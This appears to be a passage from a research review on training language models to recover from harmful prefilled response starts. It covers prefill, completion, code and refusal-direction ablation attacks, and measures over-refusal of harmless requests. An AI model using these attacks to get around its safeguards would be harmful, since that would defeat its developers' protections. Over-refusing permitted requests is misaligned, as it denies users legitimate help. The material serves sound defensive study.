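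The formula also treats the harm horizon as fixed. Once a model learns to recover from a prefix, the tokens after that prefix affect whether the response is harmful, so they are no longer beyond the horizon. The harm term then favors recovery too, so the true optimum should involve more recovery than the formula gives.

A penalty of 2.9 nats is large for one token, but the KL term averages over the model's own responses, which seldom contain such prefixes. Recovery should therefore add little to the average penalty in ordinary use, provided the change doesn't spread to harmless requests.

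The theory describes the best possible model, not how quickly training reaches it. When the model recovers with probability p, Young's penalty pushes up the recovery logit in proportion to p(1 − p), while the log loss on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples pushes it up in proportion to 1 − p. For a model that almost never recovers, with p = 0.001, these values are about 0.001 and 0.999, so with equal weight in the objective, the recovery examples push about a thousand times harder.

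### Refusing at every position

A recovery example shows the model only one point at which to turn back. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, argue that this is too few. Their method, DeRTa, also trains the model to predict the word "sorry" at every position of the harmful answer:

Loss = − E[ log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] − E[ Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) ]

A 200-token harmful answer thus gives the model 200 chances to learn to stop. The second term closely resembles Young's penalty when "sorry" is the only recovery token and the penalty isn't reduced at later positions, but the second term uses the log loss.

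Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 examples of ordinary helpfulness. None of their six attacks supplies a harmful start, but two come close. The completion attack presents the request as plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. The code attack gives the model a programming task in which the harmful request appears only as the model completes the program. The table shows attack success rates for Llama3-70B.

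| Safety training | Completion attack | Code attack | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70.6% |
| Harmful starts only | 25.0% | 88.0% | 47.3% |
| "Sorry" at every position only | 5.0% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 4.0% | 21.5% | 8.8% |

Training on harmful starts alone greatly reduced the success of the completion attack but not of the code attack. Adding "sorry" at every position helped against both. This addition gives the model more lessons per example but also teaches a much simpler response, so the comparison doesn't show which change matters more.

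The models did learn to refuse later. After ordinary training, 20 percent of the refusal words in safe responses came after the beginning, compared with 50 to 55 percent for the variants of the new method. Since a response could give harmful steps before refusing, Yuan and colleagues also used a stricter test that counted a response as safe only if it contained no harmful steps. The results barely changed, so the models usually stopped before giving any.

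### Deleting the harmful start

A refusal partway through an answer leaves the earlier harmful text in place. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead trained models to write a special reset token and start again. The software that serves the model deletes everything up to the reset token before the user receives the response, but the model can still read that text while it writes the new answer.

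Their training starts with supervised examples in which a harmful start is followed by the reset token and a safe answer. They cut each harmful answer at a point where a safety classifier already labels it unsafe, so that the model has unsafe text to react to. They then use DPO on pairs of responses with the same harmful start. The preferred response resets and answers safely, while the rejected one continues the harmful answer. Other pairs discourage resets in responses that are already safe.

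In ordinary DPO, the model can lower its loss by making only the first harmful token less likely. This design removes that weakness because both responses in a pair contain the same harmful start, so the start's probability cancels out of the loss. The model can lower the loss only by changing what it writes after the start.

DPO was essential. With supervised training alone, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2 percent of responses to the safety tests and was barely safer than before. One possible reason is that the reset token is new to the model, whereas a verbal refusal is a familiar continuation. In Young's terms, the reset token's base probability is close to zero, so training has to increase it by much more.

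After DPO, the model reset in 49.9 percent of its responses to the safety tests. Overall, 1.5 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2 percent for a model with the same training but no resets. When the start of the response was prefilled, which could be with a simple sentence of agreement, the attack success rate was 2.6 percent with resets and 85.0 percent without. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 11.6 percent with resets and 50.4 percent without.

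Optimized strings worked better than prefilled starts, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment. They succeeded on 16.5 percent of requests for Llama. Zhang, Chi and colleagues find this curious, since the strings are optimized only to produce a start that prefilling supplies directly. They suggest that a gibberish string puts the model in an unfamiliar state that weakens its safety.

Resets also depend on whoever runs the model. The attack tests assume that the attacker cannot block the reset token. A company can ensure this on its own servers but not for published weights, and anyone who runs them can also read the text before the reset.

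### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

The methods so far train the model on a refusal or reset that someone else has supplied after the harmful start. RECAP, a method from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2026), instead has the model write its own continuation of a start that the trainer imposes, and rewards it for recovering. The training on the continuation is therefore on-policy.

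RECAP trains models that reason before they answer. For half of the harmful requests, the reasoning begins with up to 500 words written by a less safe model working toward a harmful answer. The model being trained then makes 16 attempts to finish the reasoning and answer the request. A reward model scores the final answers, and training makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely. The updates exclude the supplied words.

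This works only if some attempts recover. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of recovering, at least one of 16 succeeds 56 percent of the time, but with a 0.1 percent chance this falls to 1.6 percent. The actual reward is a continuous score, so attempts can differ even when none fully recovers. The models here already recovered often enough. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, gave safe answers to 45 percent of harmful requests when supplied with flawed reasoning.

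Peng and colleagues compare RECAP with DAPO, which trains the model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the same 5,000 requests but without supplied reasoning. The table shows the share of safe answers to harmful requests, except in the last column, which shows the share of helpful answers on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python program.

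| Model and training | Safe, no start | Safe, flawed reasoning supplied | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 90.4% |
| With DAPO | 96.8% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
| With RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.7% | 49.2% | 96.0% |
| With DAPO | 99.0% | 80.5% | 96.8% |
| With RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 96.8% |

Comparing RECAP with DAPO comes close to the comparison missing from the research on self-distillation, because the two methods differ mainly in whether the trainer supplies harmful starts. The Qwen model is equally safe after either kind of training when no one supplies the start of its response. When someone supplies flawed reasoning, about 20 percent of its answers are unsafe after DAPO and about 2 percent after RECAP. This is strong evidence that training on supplied starts teaches the model something it doesn't learn from its own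 responses.

Ordinary reinforcement learning still accounts for about 64 percent of the total improvement on both models. As with self-distillation, this gain could come from generalization or from correcting the models' own early harmful responses.

In further tests on the Llama model, supplying reasoning that was already safe gave worse results than DAPO, apparently because the model could earn the reward by continuing what it was given. Supplying flawed reasoning for every harmful request also worked less well than supplying it for half, because the model then got no practice in starting safely by itself. Qi and colleagues guard against the same problem by setting k to 0 half the time.

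### Over-refusal and lost capability

A model can score perfectly on safety tests by refusing everything, so the most important side effect to measure is the refusal of harmless requests. This effect varies greatly between methods. DeRTa raised Llama3-70B's rate of unnecessary refusals on XSTest from 18.8 to 64.0 percent. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found no such increase in Gemma-2-9B after training with Qi and colleagues' method. The trained model refused 12.8 percent of XSTest requests, compared with 14.0 percent for the original.

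The difference probably comes from how strongly each method promotes refusal and what it uses to offset this. DeRTa trains the model to say "sorry" at every position after a harmful request, including the first, and its helpfulness data did not specifically include harmless requests that sound harmful. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 such examples, the rate of unnecessary refusals fell to 18.0 percent, but the average ASR rose from 8.8 to 13.2 percent. The 200 examples came from XSTest, and the remaining XSTest requests served as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on borderline requests from other sources.

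RECAP deals with over-refusal by training models to recover from overcautious starts as well as harmful ones. For some harmless requests, it supplies an overcautious model's reasoning toward a refusal, and the model being trained has to change course and help. This may explain why models trained with RECAP became safer than those trained with DAPO without refusing more.

The losses in general ability are mostly small. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent after Qi and colleagues' training. DeRTa lowered the average helpfulness score of the already aligned Llama3-70B-Instruct from 89.3 to 87.0. RECAP's mathematics scores matched or exceeded those of DAPO on all three tests. These are small models by current standards, and the benchmarks could miss narrower losses.

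Resets slow responses. On safety tests, the Llama model took about a second longer to produce its first useful token and produced about 12 percent less useful text per second. Some resets discarded a safe beginning. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks, so most users would hardly notice the delay.

Another objection is that a refusal in the middle of a sentence is unnatural. Qi and colleagues agree that their examples aren't coherent text. This incoherence matters little if only attackers see it, but a mistaken refusal partway through an ordinary answer would be confusing. Young notes that stopping partway may sometimes be worse than finishing and adding context. Someone who receives half of the first-aid instructions might be better off with all of them and a warning.

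A full reset avoids the broken sentence but can discard a lot of good text. In *Backtracking for Safety*, Sel and colleagues (2025) object to deleting pages of a response because of one toxic phrase. Their method goes back to the problem and replaces only the affected passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a shorter procedure in which the model states the type of violation and how many tokens to go back, then continues from that point.

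### Recovery or familiarity with the format

A model might do well on these tests without learning to recover in general. Every recovery example joins a harmful passage to a standard refusal, so the model could learn to recognize only that pattern. The best evidence against this is that the protection still works when the harmful text in testing comes from a different model than the harmful text in training. Qi and colleagues trained on one model's harmful answers and tested on another's. Peng and colleagues trained on flawed reasoning from a model with 7 billion parameters and tested on reasoning from one with 1.5 billion.

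The later study *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker evidence on this point. It reuses RECAP's supplied reasoning for half of its training data, but it uses the same procedure to generate the starts for training and testing, so a good score could partly reflect the model's familiarity with that procedure.

Recovery learned from harmful starts can be narrow. In DeRTa's experiments, a code attack still succeeded 88 percent of the time after this training, even though the model had learned to stop many harmful answers in plain text. Lyu and colleagues address this coverage problem by searching for the harmful passages that the current model is most likely to continue and training on those. As in DAgger, the choice of starts depends on the model's weaknesses, but the model doesn't have to write the starts itself.

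*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) varies the model's internal state as well as the text. During training, the method supplies harmful starts and randomly removes the direction in the activations associated with refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction.

Seeing the model notice the problem and change course would be even more convincing. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for such self-reflection in the Qwen model's reasoning. When they supplied flawed reasoning, self-reflection appeared in 83.4 percent of cases after RECAP and 59.7 percent after DAPO. But self-reflection doesn't seem to be necessary for a safe answer. When the researchers replaced the entire reasoning and let the model write only the answer, the RECAP models still answered safely 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 percent for DAPO. The models could not reflect before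 answering in this test, but they could still choose the first word of the answer, so RECAP may have strengthened the opening refusal as well as taught the model to correct its reasoning.

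## How far does learned recovery reach, and what fails beyond it?

Training on recovery examples protects a model well when the harmful start in a test resembles the ones in training. The protection weakens when researchers test trained models on longer harmful starts or on harmful text later in a response, although the models' internal activations still differ clearly between harmful and harmless text.

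### Longer starts and later positions

Lyu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the requests, refusals and harmful answers that Qi and colleagues had published. The first learned only ordinary refusals. The second learned to refuse after a harmful start of 50 tokens, a simpler form of Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The third learned to resume refusing after a 50-token harmful passage interrupted a refusal. The researchers also trained all three on ordinary instructions to keep them helpful.

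The researchers placed harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens either at the start of the response or inside a refusal. In the second case, they cut off a written refusal at a random point, added the opening of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Harmful text in the test | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
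|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | At the start | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary refusals | Inside a refusal | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Harmful starts | At the start | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Harmful starts | Inside a refusal | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Harmful text inside refusals | At the start | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Harmful text inside refusals | Inside a refusal | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

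With ordinary training, a model continues a harmful passage about as often when the passage follows the start of a refusal as when it opens the response.

Training on 50-token starts still cuts the rate at 100 tokens from 84.3 to 20.9 percent. The rate is also lower at 25 tokens than at 50. If the model had only become familiar with 50-token starts, it should have done worse on shorter ones too. A longer harmful start therefore seems to make recovery harder in itself. This resembles the accumulation of errors in compounding-error theory, except that the model didn't write the harmful text.

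The position of the harmful text also matters. The model trained on harmful starts fails much more often when the same kind of text appears inside a refusal instead of at the start. Training on examples with harmful text inside a refusal nearly removes this weakness and protects almost as well against ordinary harmful starts.

Some of the training passages probably came very early in the refusal, which makes this transfer less surprising. For each example, Lyu and colleagues drew 32 random positions and trained on the one where the current model was most inclined to continue the harmful text. In a refusal of 150 tokens, 32 random draws include at least one of the first five positions about two-thirds of the time.

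They ranked the positions by this score:

Score = average log P(next harmful tokens) − average log P(most likely refusal opening)

The refusal opening is the likeliest of a set of four. If the model gives each of the next harmful tokens a probability of 0.5 and each token of that opening a probability of 0.05, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.05, or about 2.3. A high score means that the model strongly prefers continuing the harmful response to refusing at that point.

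Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other models:

| Model | Training | Start, 25 tokens | Start, 50 | Start, 75 | Start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful starts | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% | 18.3–35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inside refusals | 1.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 23.1% | 1.9–10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful starts | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% | 13.2–24.8% |
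| Gemma-2-9B | Inside refusals | 13.8% | 18.1% | 27.1% | 29.2% | 0.3–6.6% |

After training on harmful starts, Llama-3.1-8B's rate jumps from 4.2 percent at the trained length to 20.6 percent 25 tokens beyond it. This looks more like a boundary, while Llama 2's rate rises gradually. For Gemma, training inside refusals protects less well against ordinary harmful starts of every length than training on those starts does, so training with one placement doesn't fully replace training with the other.

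A harmful passage inside a refusal is more useful as a test of generalization than as a new threat, because an attacker who can write part of a refusal can also write the start of the response. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on such refusals reduced the success rate of another attack, which uses optimized strings, from 34.5 percent to 2.5 percent on 200 HarmBench requests. But this comparison leaves out the versions trained on ordinary refusals or harmful starts, so we can't tell how much the placement of the harmful passage contributed.

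### Hundreds of harmful tokens

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested much longer starts. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and gave the beginnings of its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, to other models. Two of those models, versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B, had been trained with Qi and colleagues' method to recover from harmful starts of up to 100 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, these two models refused about 40 percent of the time.

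The results for Gemma-2-9B at 500 tokens show how much this training achieves and how much it leaves undone:

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model refuses | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Model with recovery training refuses | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Original model refuses when a new turn is opened | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
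| Probe on the original model flags the text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

When a response begins with harmful text five times as long as the longest harmful start used in recovery training, the training raises the refusal rate from almost zero to about half. The refusal rates again count only stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. A refusal also comes after several hundred tokens of harmful text, though in this test the attacker already had that text.

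Harmless fine-tuning can quickly remove learned recovery. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless Alpaca instructions for only 50 steps, its refusal rate on responses that began with 100 harmful tokens fell from 90 to 10 percent. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made refusals more resistant to harmless fine-tuning, but they tested requests without a harmful start to the response. A model can apparently still refuse at the start of a response after losing most of its ability to recover from a harmful one.

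### Reading harm from activations

The probe in the last row of the table is the linear classifier described earlier, which reads a model's activations at inserted tokens that open a new turn. It uses the activations at one of these tokens, in one of the model's middle layers, to calculate:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the language model. Because the formula is linear, the probe can work well only if the activations for harmful and harmless text already differ in a simple way.

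The probe's 600,000 training examples came from measurements from the first 500 tokens of each answer in about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. In tests on several model families, the probe flagged almost every harmful start, including starts of 2,500 tokens, five times the longest in training.

A probe that flagged everything would do equally well on this test, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their probe during ordinary answers to harmless questions. They checked each answer repeatedly and counted an error if any check raised a flag. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate was at most 1.8 percent on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and 0.4 percent on XSTest.

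The probe's scores are near-perfect, but its task is fairly easy because an answer is usually openly harmful after 500 tokens. Two separate safety classifiers reading the same text caught 91 to 99.6 percent of the cases in the table. The probe's success shows that the model's activations contain information about harm, but not that the model has detected anything subtle.

*Any-Depth Alignment* gives conflicting accounts of the probe's training data. The main text lists two public collections of conversations as the source, but an appendix attributes the harmful examples to the fine-tuned GPT model that also wrote the test starts. If the appendix is right, the probe could have learned partly to recognize that model's style.

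Style probably does not explain the whole result, because the probe also worked in another of the paper's tests, where the model under attack wrote the harmful answers itself. Across the four attacks in that test, all of which alter the request, the probe reduced the average success rate against Gemma-2-9B from more than 50 percent to 2 percent. A more direct way to test for the effect of style would be to have the fine-tuned GPT model write long answers to harmless requests and count how many the probe flags.

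### Two ways to fail

A model might continue a harmful answer because it doesn't recognize the harm. It might also recognize the harm but not act on it. The explanations for shallow refusals differ on which failure to expect:

| Explanation | Expected failure after a harmful start |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar text confuses the model | It doesn't recognize the harm |
| Training had no refusals after harmful starts | Either one, depending on what the model learned elsewhere |
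| The tendency to continue a response outweighs refusal | It recognizes the harm but continues |
| Later tokens received little safety training signal | It may recognize the harm from pretraining but hasn't learned to refuse there |

Zhang and colleagues found that, at the inserted tokens, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the response and became easier to tell apart as it went on. Under the usual account of compounding error, which is closest to the idea in the top row, a learner makes more mistakes as it moves further from familiar states, so its recognition of harm should instead get worse as the harmful text gets longer.

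This is evidence against general confusion, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. A model can learn to recognize harmful text without any refusal training, because pretraining includes many discussions of crime, weapons and other dangers. But recognizing such text in its own response doesn't by itself make the model stop.

The inserted tokens may themselves prompt the assessment that the probe reads. Zhang and colleagues tracked several internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 during one harmful answer, and found them almost inactive throughout the answer but strongly active at the inserted tokens. This is consistent with that possibility, but it is a single example, and the tool used to find the features came from the base model.

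### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can find a pattern in a model's activations even if the pattern has no effect on what the model writes. It can also learn something that merely tends to accompany harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this second problem in probes that classify requests. Their accuracy was above 98 percent on new examples from the datasets used in training, but fell to between 0 and 43 percent on requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, which weren't used in training.

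Those two datasets contain only harmful requests, so an accuracy of zero means a probe labeled every request harmless. This could happen if the probe's threshold was wrong for the new data, even if harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. A further experiment gives better evidence that the probes relied on wording. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so a request about weapons might become one about baking. The probes still labeled 63 to 92 percent of these requests harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes labeled 83 to 100 percent of them harmless.

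This doesn't overturn Zhang and colleagues' result, because their probe reads responses and worked on several datasets it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues' probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 0.4 percent in Zhang and colleagues' test. But the answers to these requests are usually plainly harmless, so a probe that reads answers has an easier task. We still can't tell from high accuracy whether the model uses the signal.

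To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the response changes. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) did this with small models. The attack supplied a short phrase of agreement and no harmful content. In four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, it reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 63–100 percent to at most 5 percent.

When the models complied with a request, a probe at the request's last token still scored it as harmful, with averages of 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. As Kwon points out, the attack couldn't have changed this score. A language model processes text from left to right, so words added to the response don't affect activations at the request. The result shows that the model had represented the request as harmful before it complied, but not what happened to that information once the response began.

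Kwon's other experiments test this more directly, using 100 harmful requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused at most 7 percent of the time after the supplied phrase. Kwon compared each change to the activations with a control change of the same size.

| Change | Refusals | Refusals with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction throughout the response | 48% | 14% |
| Add a "refusing state" early in the response | 74% | 0% |
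| Block early attention to the supplied phrase | 24% | 1% |

The harm direction is the direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding it to the response restored many refusals, so the model can use this information even after someone else has started its answer. But random directions also restored some refusals, and one restored 60 percent. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the continuation, after which the model defaults to refusing.

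For the refusing state, Kwon took the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, using requests that weren't in the test. Adding this difference on harmless requests raised refusals only from 12 to 18 percent, so the effect still depended on what the user had asked for. Activations during a refusal also contain information about its wording, but this result suggests that the change didn't simply make the model write those words.

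The attention experiment tested whether the model has to keep drawing on the supplied phrase to continue complying. Kwon prevented the first nine tokens that the model wrote from taking information directly from the phrase. Refusals rose to 24 percent, and the share of responses with harmful instructions fell from 51 to 18 percent. Blocking the same connections later in the response had almost no effect.

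Blocking early attention also reduced harmful content in the Qwen base model, which had no safety training, from 64 to 25 percent. The supplied phrase therefore can't work only by switching off a mechanism that safety training created. This fits Lyu and colleagues' explanation that a model complies because it tends to continue what it has begun. Safety training still made some difference, since when the block took probability away from compliance, about eight times as much of it shifted to refusal in the aligned model as in the base model.

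The model's recognition of harm also had some influence on whether it refused, even without any change to its activations. When Kwon used a weaker opening phrase, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. Across pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50 percent by chance. Differences in topic or severity might explain part of this.

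Kwon's experiments cover a much shorter stretch of text than Zhang and colleagues' tests. The "whole response" in the harm-direction experiment was the supplied phrase and 18 more tokens, so even its second half is near the start of a normal answer. The effects also depend on the model, as blocking attention produced similar results in Phi-3-mini but didn't clearly restore refusals in the aligned Qwen2.5-7B.

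### From recognition to refusal

Other research supports the idea that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3, whose developer releases versions from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content had formed by the end of pretraining, whereas the direction associated with refusal mostly appeared in later training. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25 percent to zero but left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged.

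Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the moral representation between matched requests. In OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a single direction related to harm, while moral judgment used much more of the representation. A probe could therefore find information about harm that the model's refusals don't use. Refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, however, seemed to use broader moral information.

*How Alignment Routes* locates a small attention component, in twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, that reads detected content and activates deeper components that promote refusal. If a harmful start to the response keeps this component from activating, the model could recognize harm without refusing.

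The training method also affects how a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) separately trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters using each of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by fine-tuning on reasoning.

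They then strengthened the refusal direction in two groups of layers: "recognition" layers, where harmful and harmless requests differed most, and "execution" layers, where swapping activations had the largest effect on refusal. For Gemma-2-9B trained on reasoning, doing so in the recognition layers reduced the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the execution layers. For Qwen3-8B after ordinary fine-tuning, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

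This result doesn't establish that poor recognition is the main problem. The attacks in this test disguised the request, which can make harm harder to recognize, whereas a harmful start leaves the request unchanged. In Gemma, the recognition layers also come before most of the execution layers, so a change there passes through more of the network and could have a larger effect for that reason alone.

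### Training without the refusal direction

If recovery examples teach a model a new way to refuse, it should still be able to refuse when someone removes its usual refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tests this, along with a training method that removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. For activations h and a refusal direction r of length 1, the removal is:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

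This subtracts the component of the activations along r, and the model has to learn to write a refusal from what remains. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Harmful start supplied | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal, no recovery examples | 83.7% | 0.0% |
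| Random removal and recovery examples | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each kind of practice protects almost entirely against its own problem and hardly at all against the other. Randomly removing the refusal direction during training teaches the model to refuse without it, but the model still complies after a harmful start. A damaged refusal direction therefore can't be the only reason harmful starts work. The model also needs practice refusing after such a start, as the missing-coverage explanation predicts.

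More training on ordinary refusals is a poor substitute for training on recovery. It barely helped Llama 3 when a response began with harmful text, and it raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B from 30.1 to 64.5 percent.

Removing the direction more often made the models refuse more harmless requests. With recovery examples alone, Llama 3 refused 20.0 percent of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The rate rose to 28.5 percent at the researchers' preferred removal setting and to 49.5 percent when they removed the direction everywhere.

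Recovery examples nearly eliminated the model's vulnerability to harmful starts, but it still depended on its original refusal direction. Llama 2 and Gemma did too. Removing the direction after recovery training led Llama 2 to comply with 80.6 percent of harmful requests and Gemma with 77.4 percent. This dependence supports the earlier suggestion that recovery training mainly teaches a model when to use a way of refusing it already has. It could also explain why recovery training works less well when the harmful text is longer or appears elsewhere.
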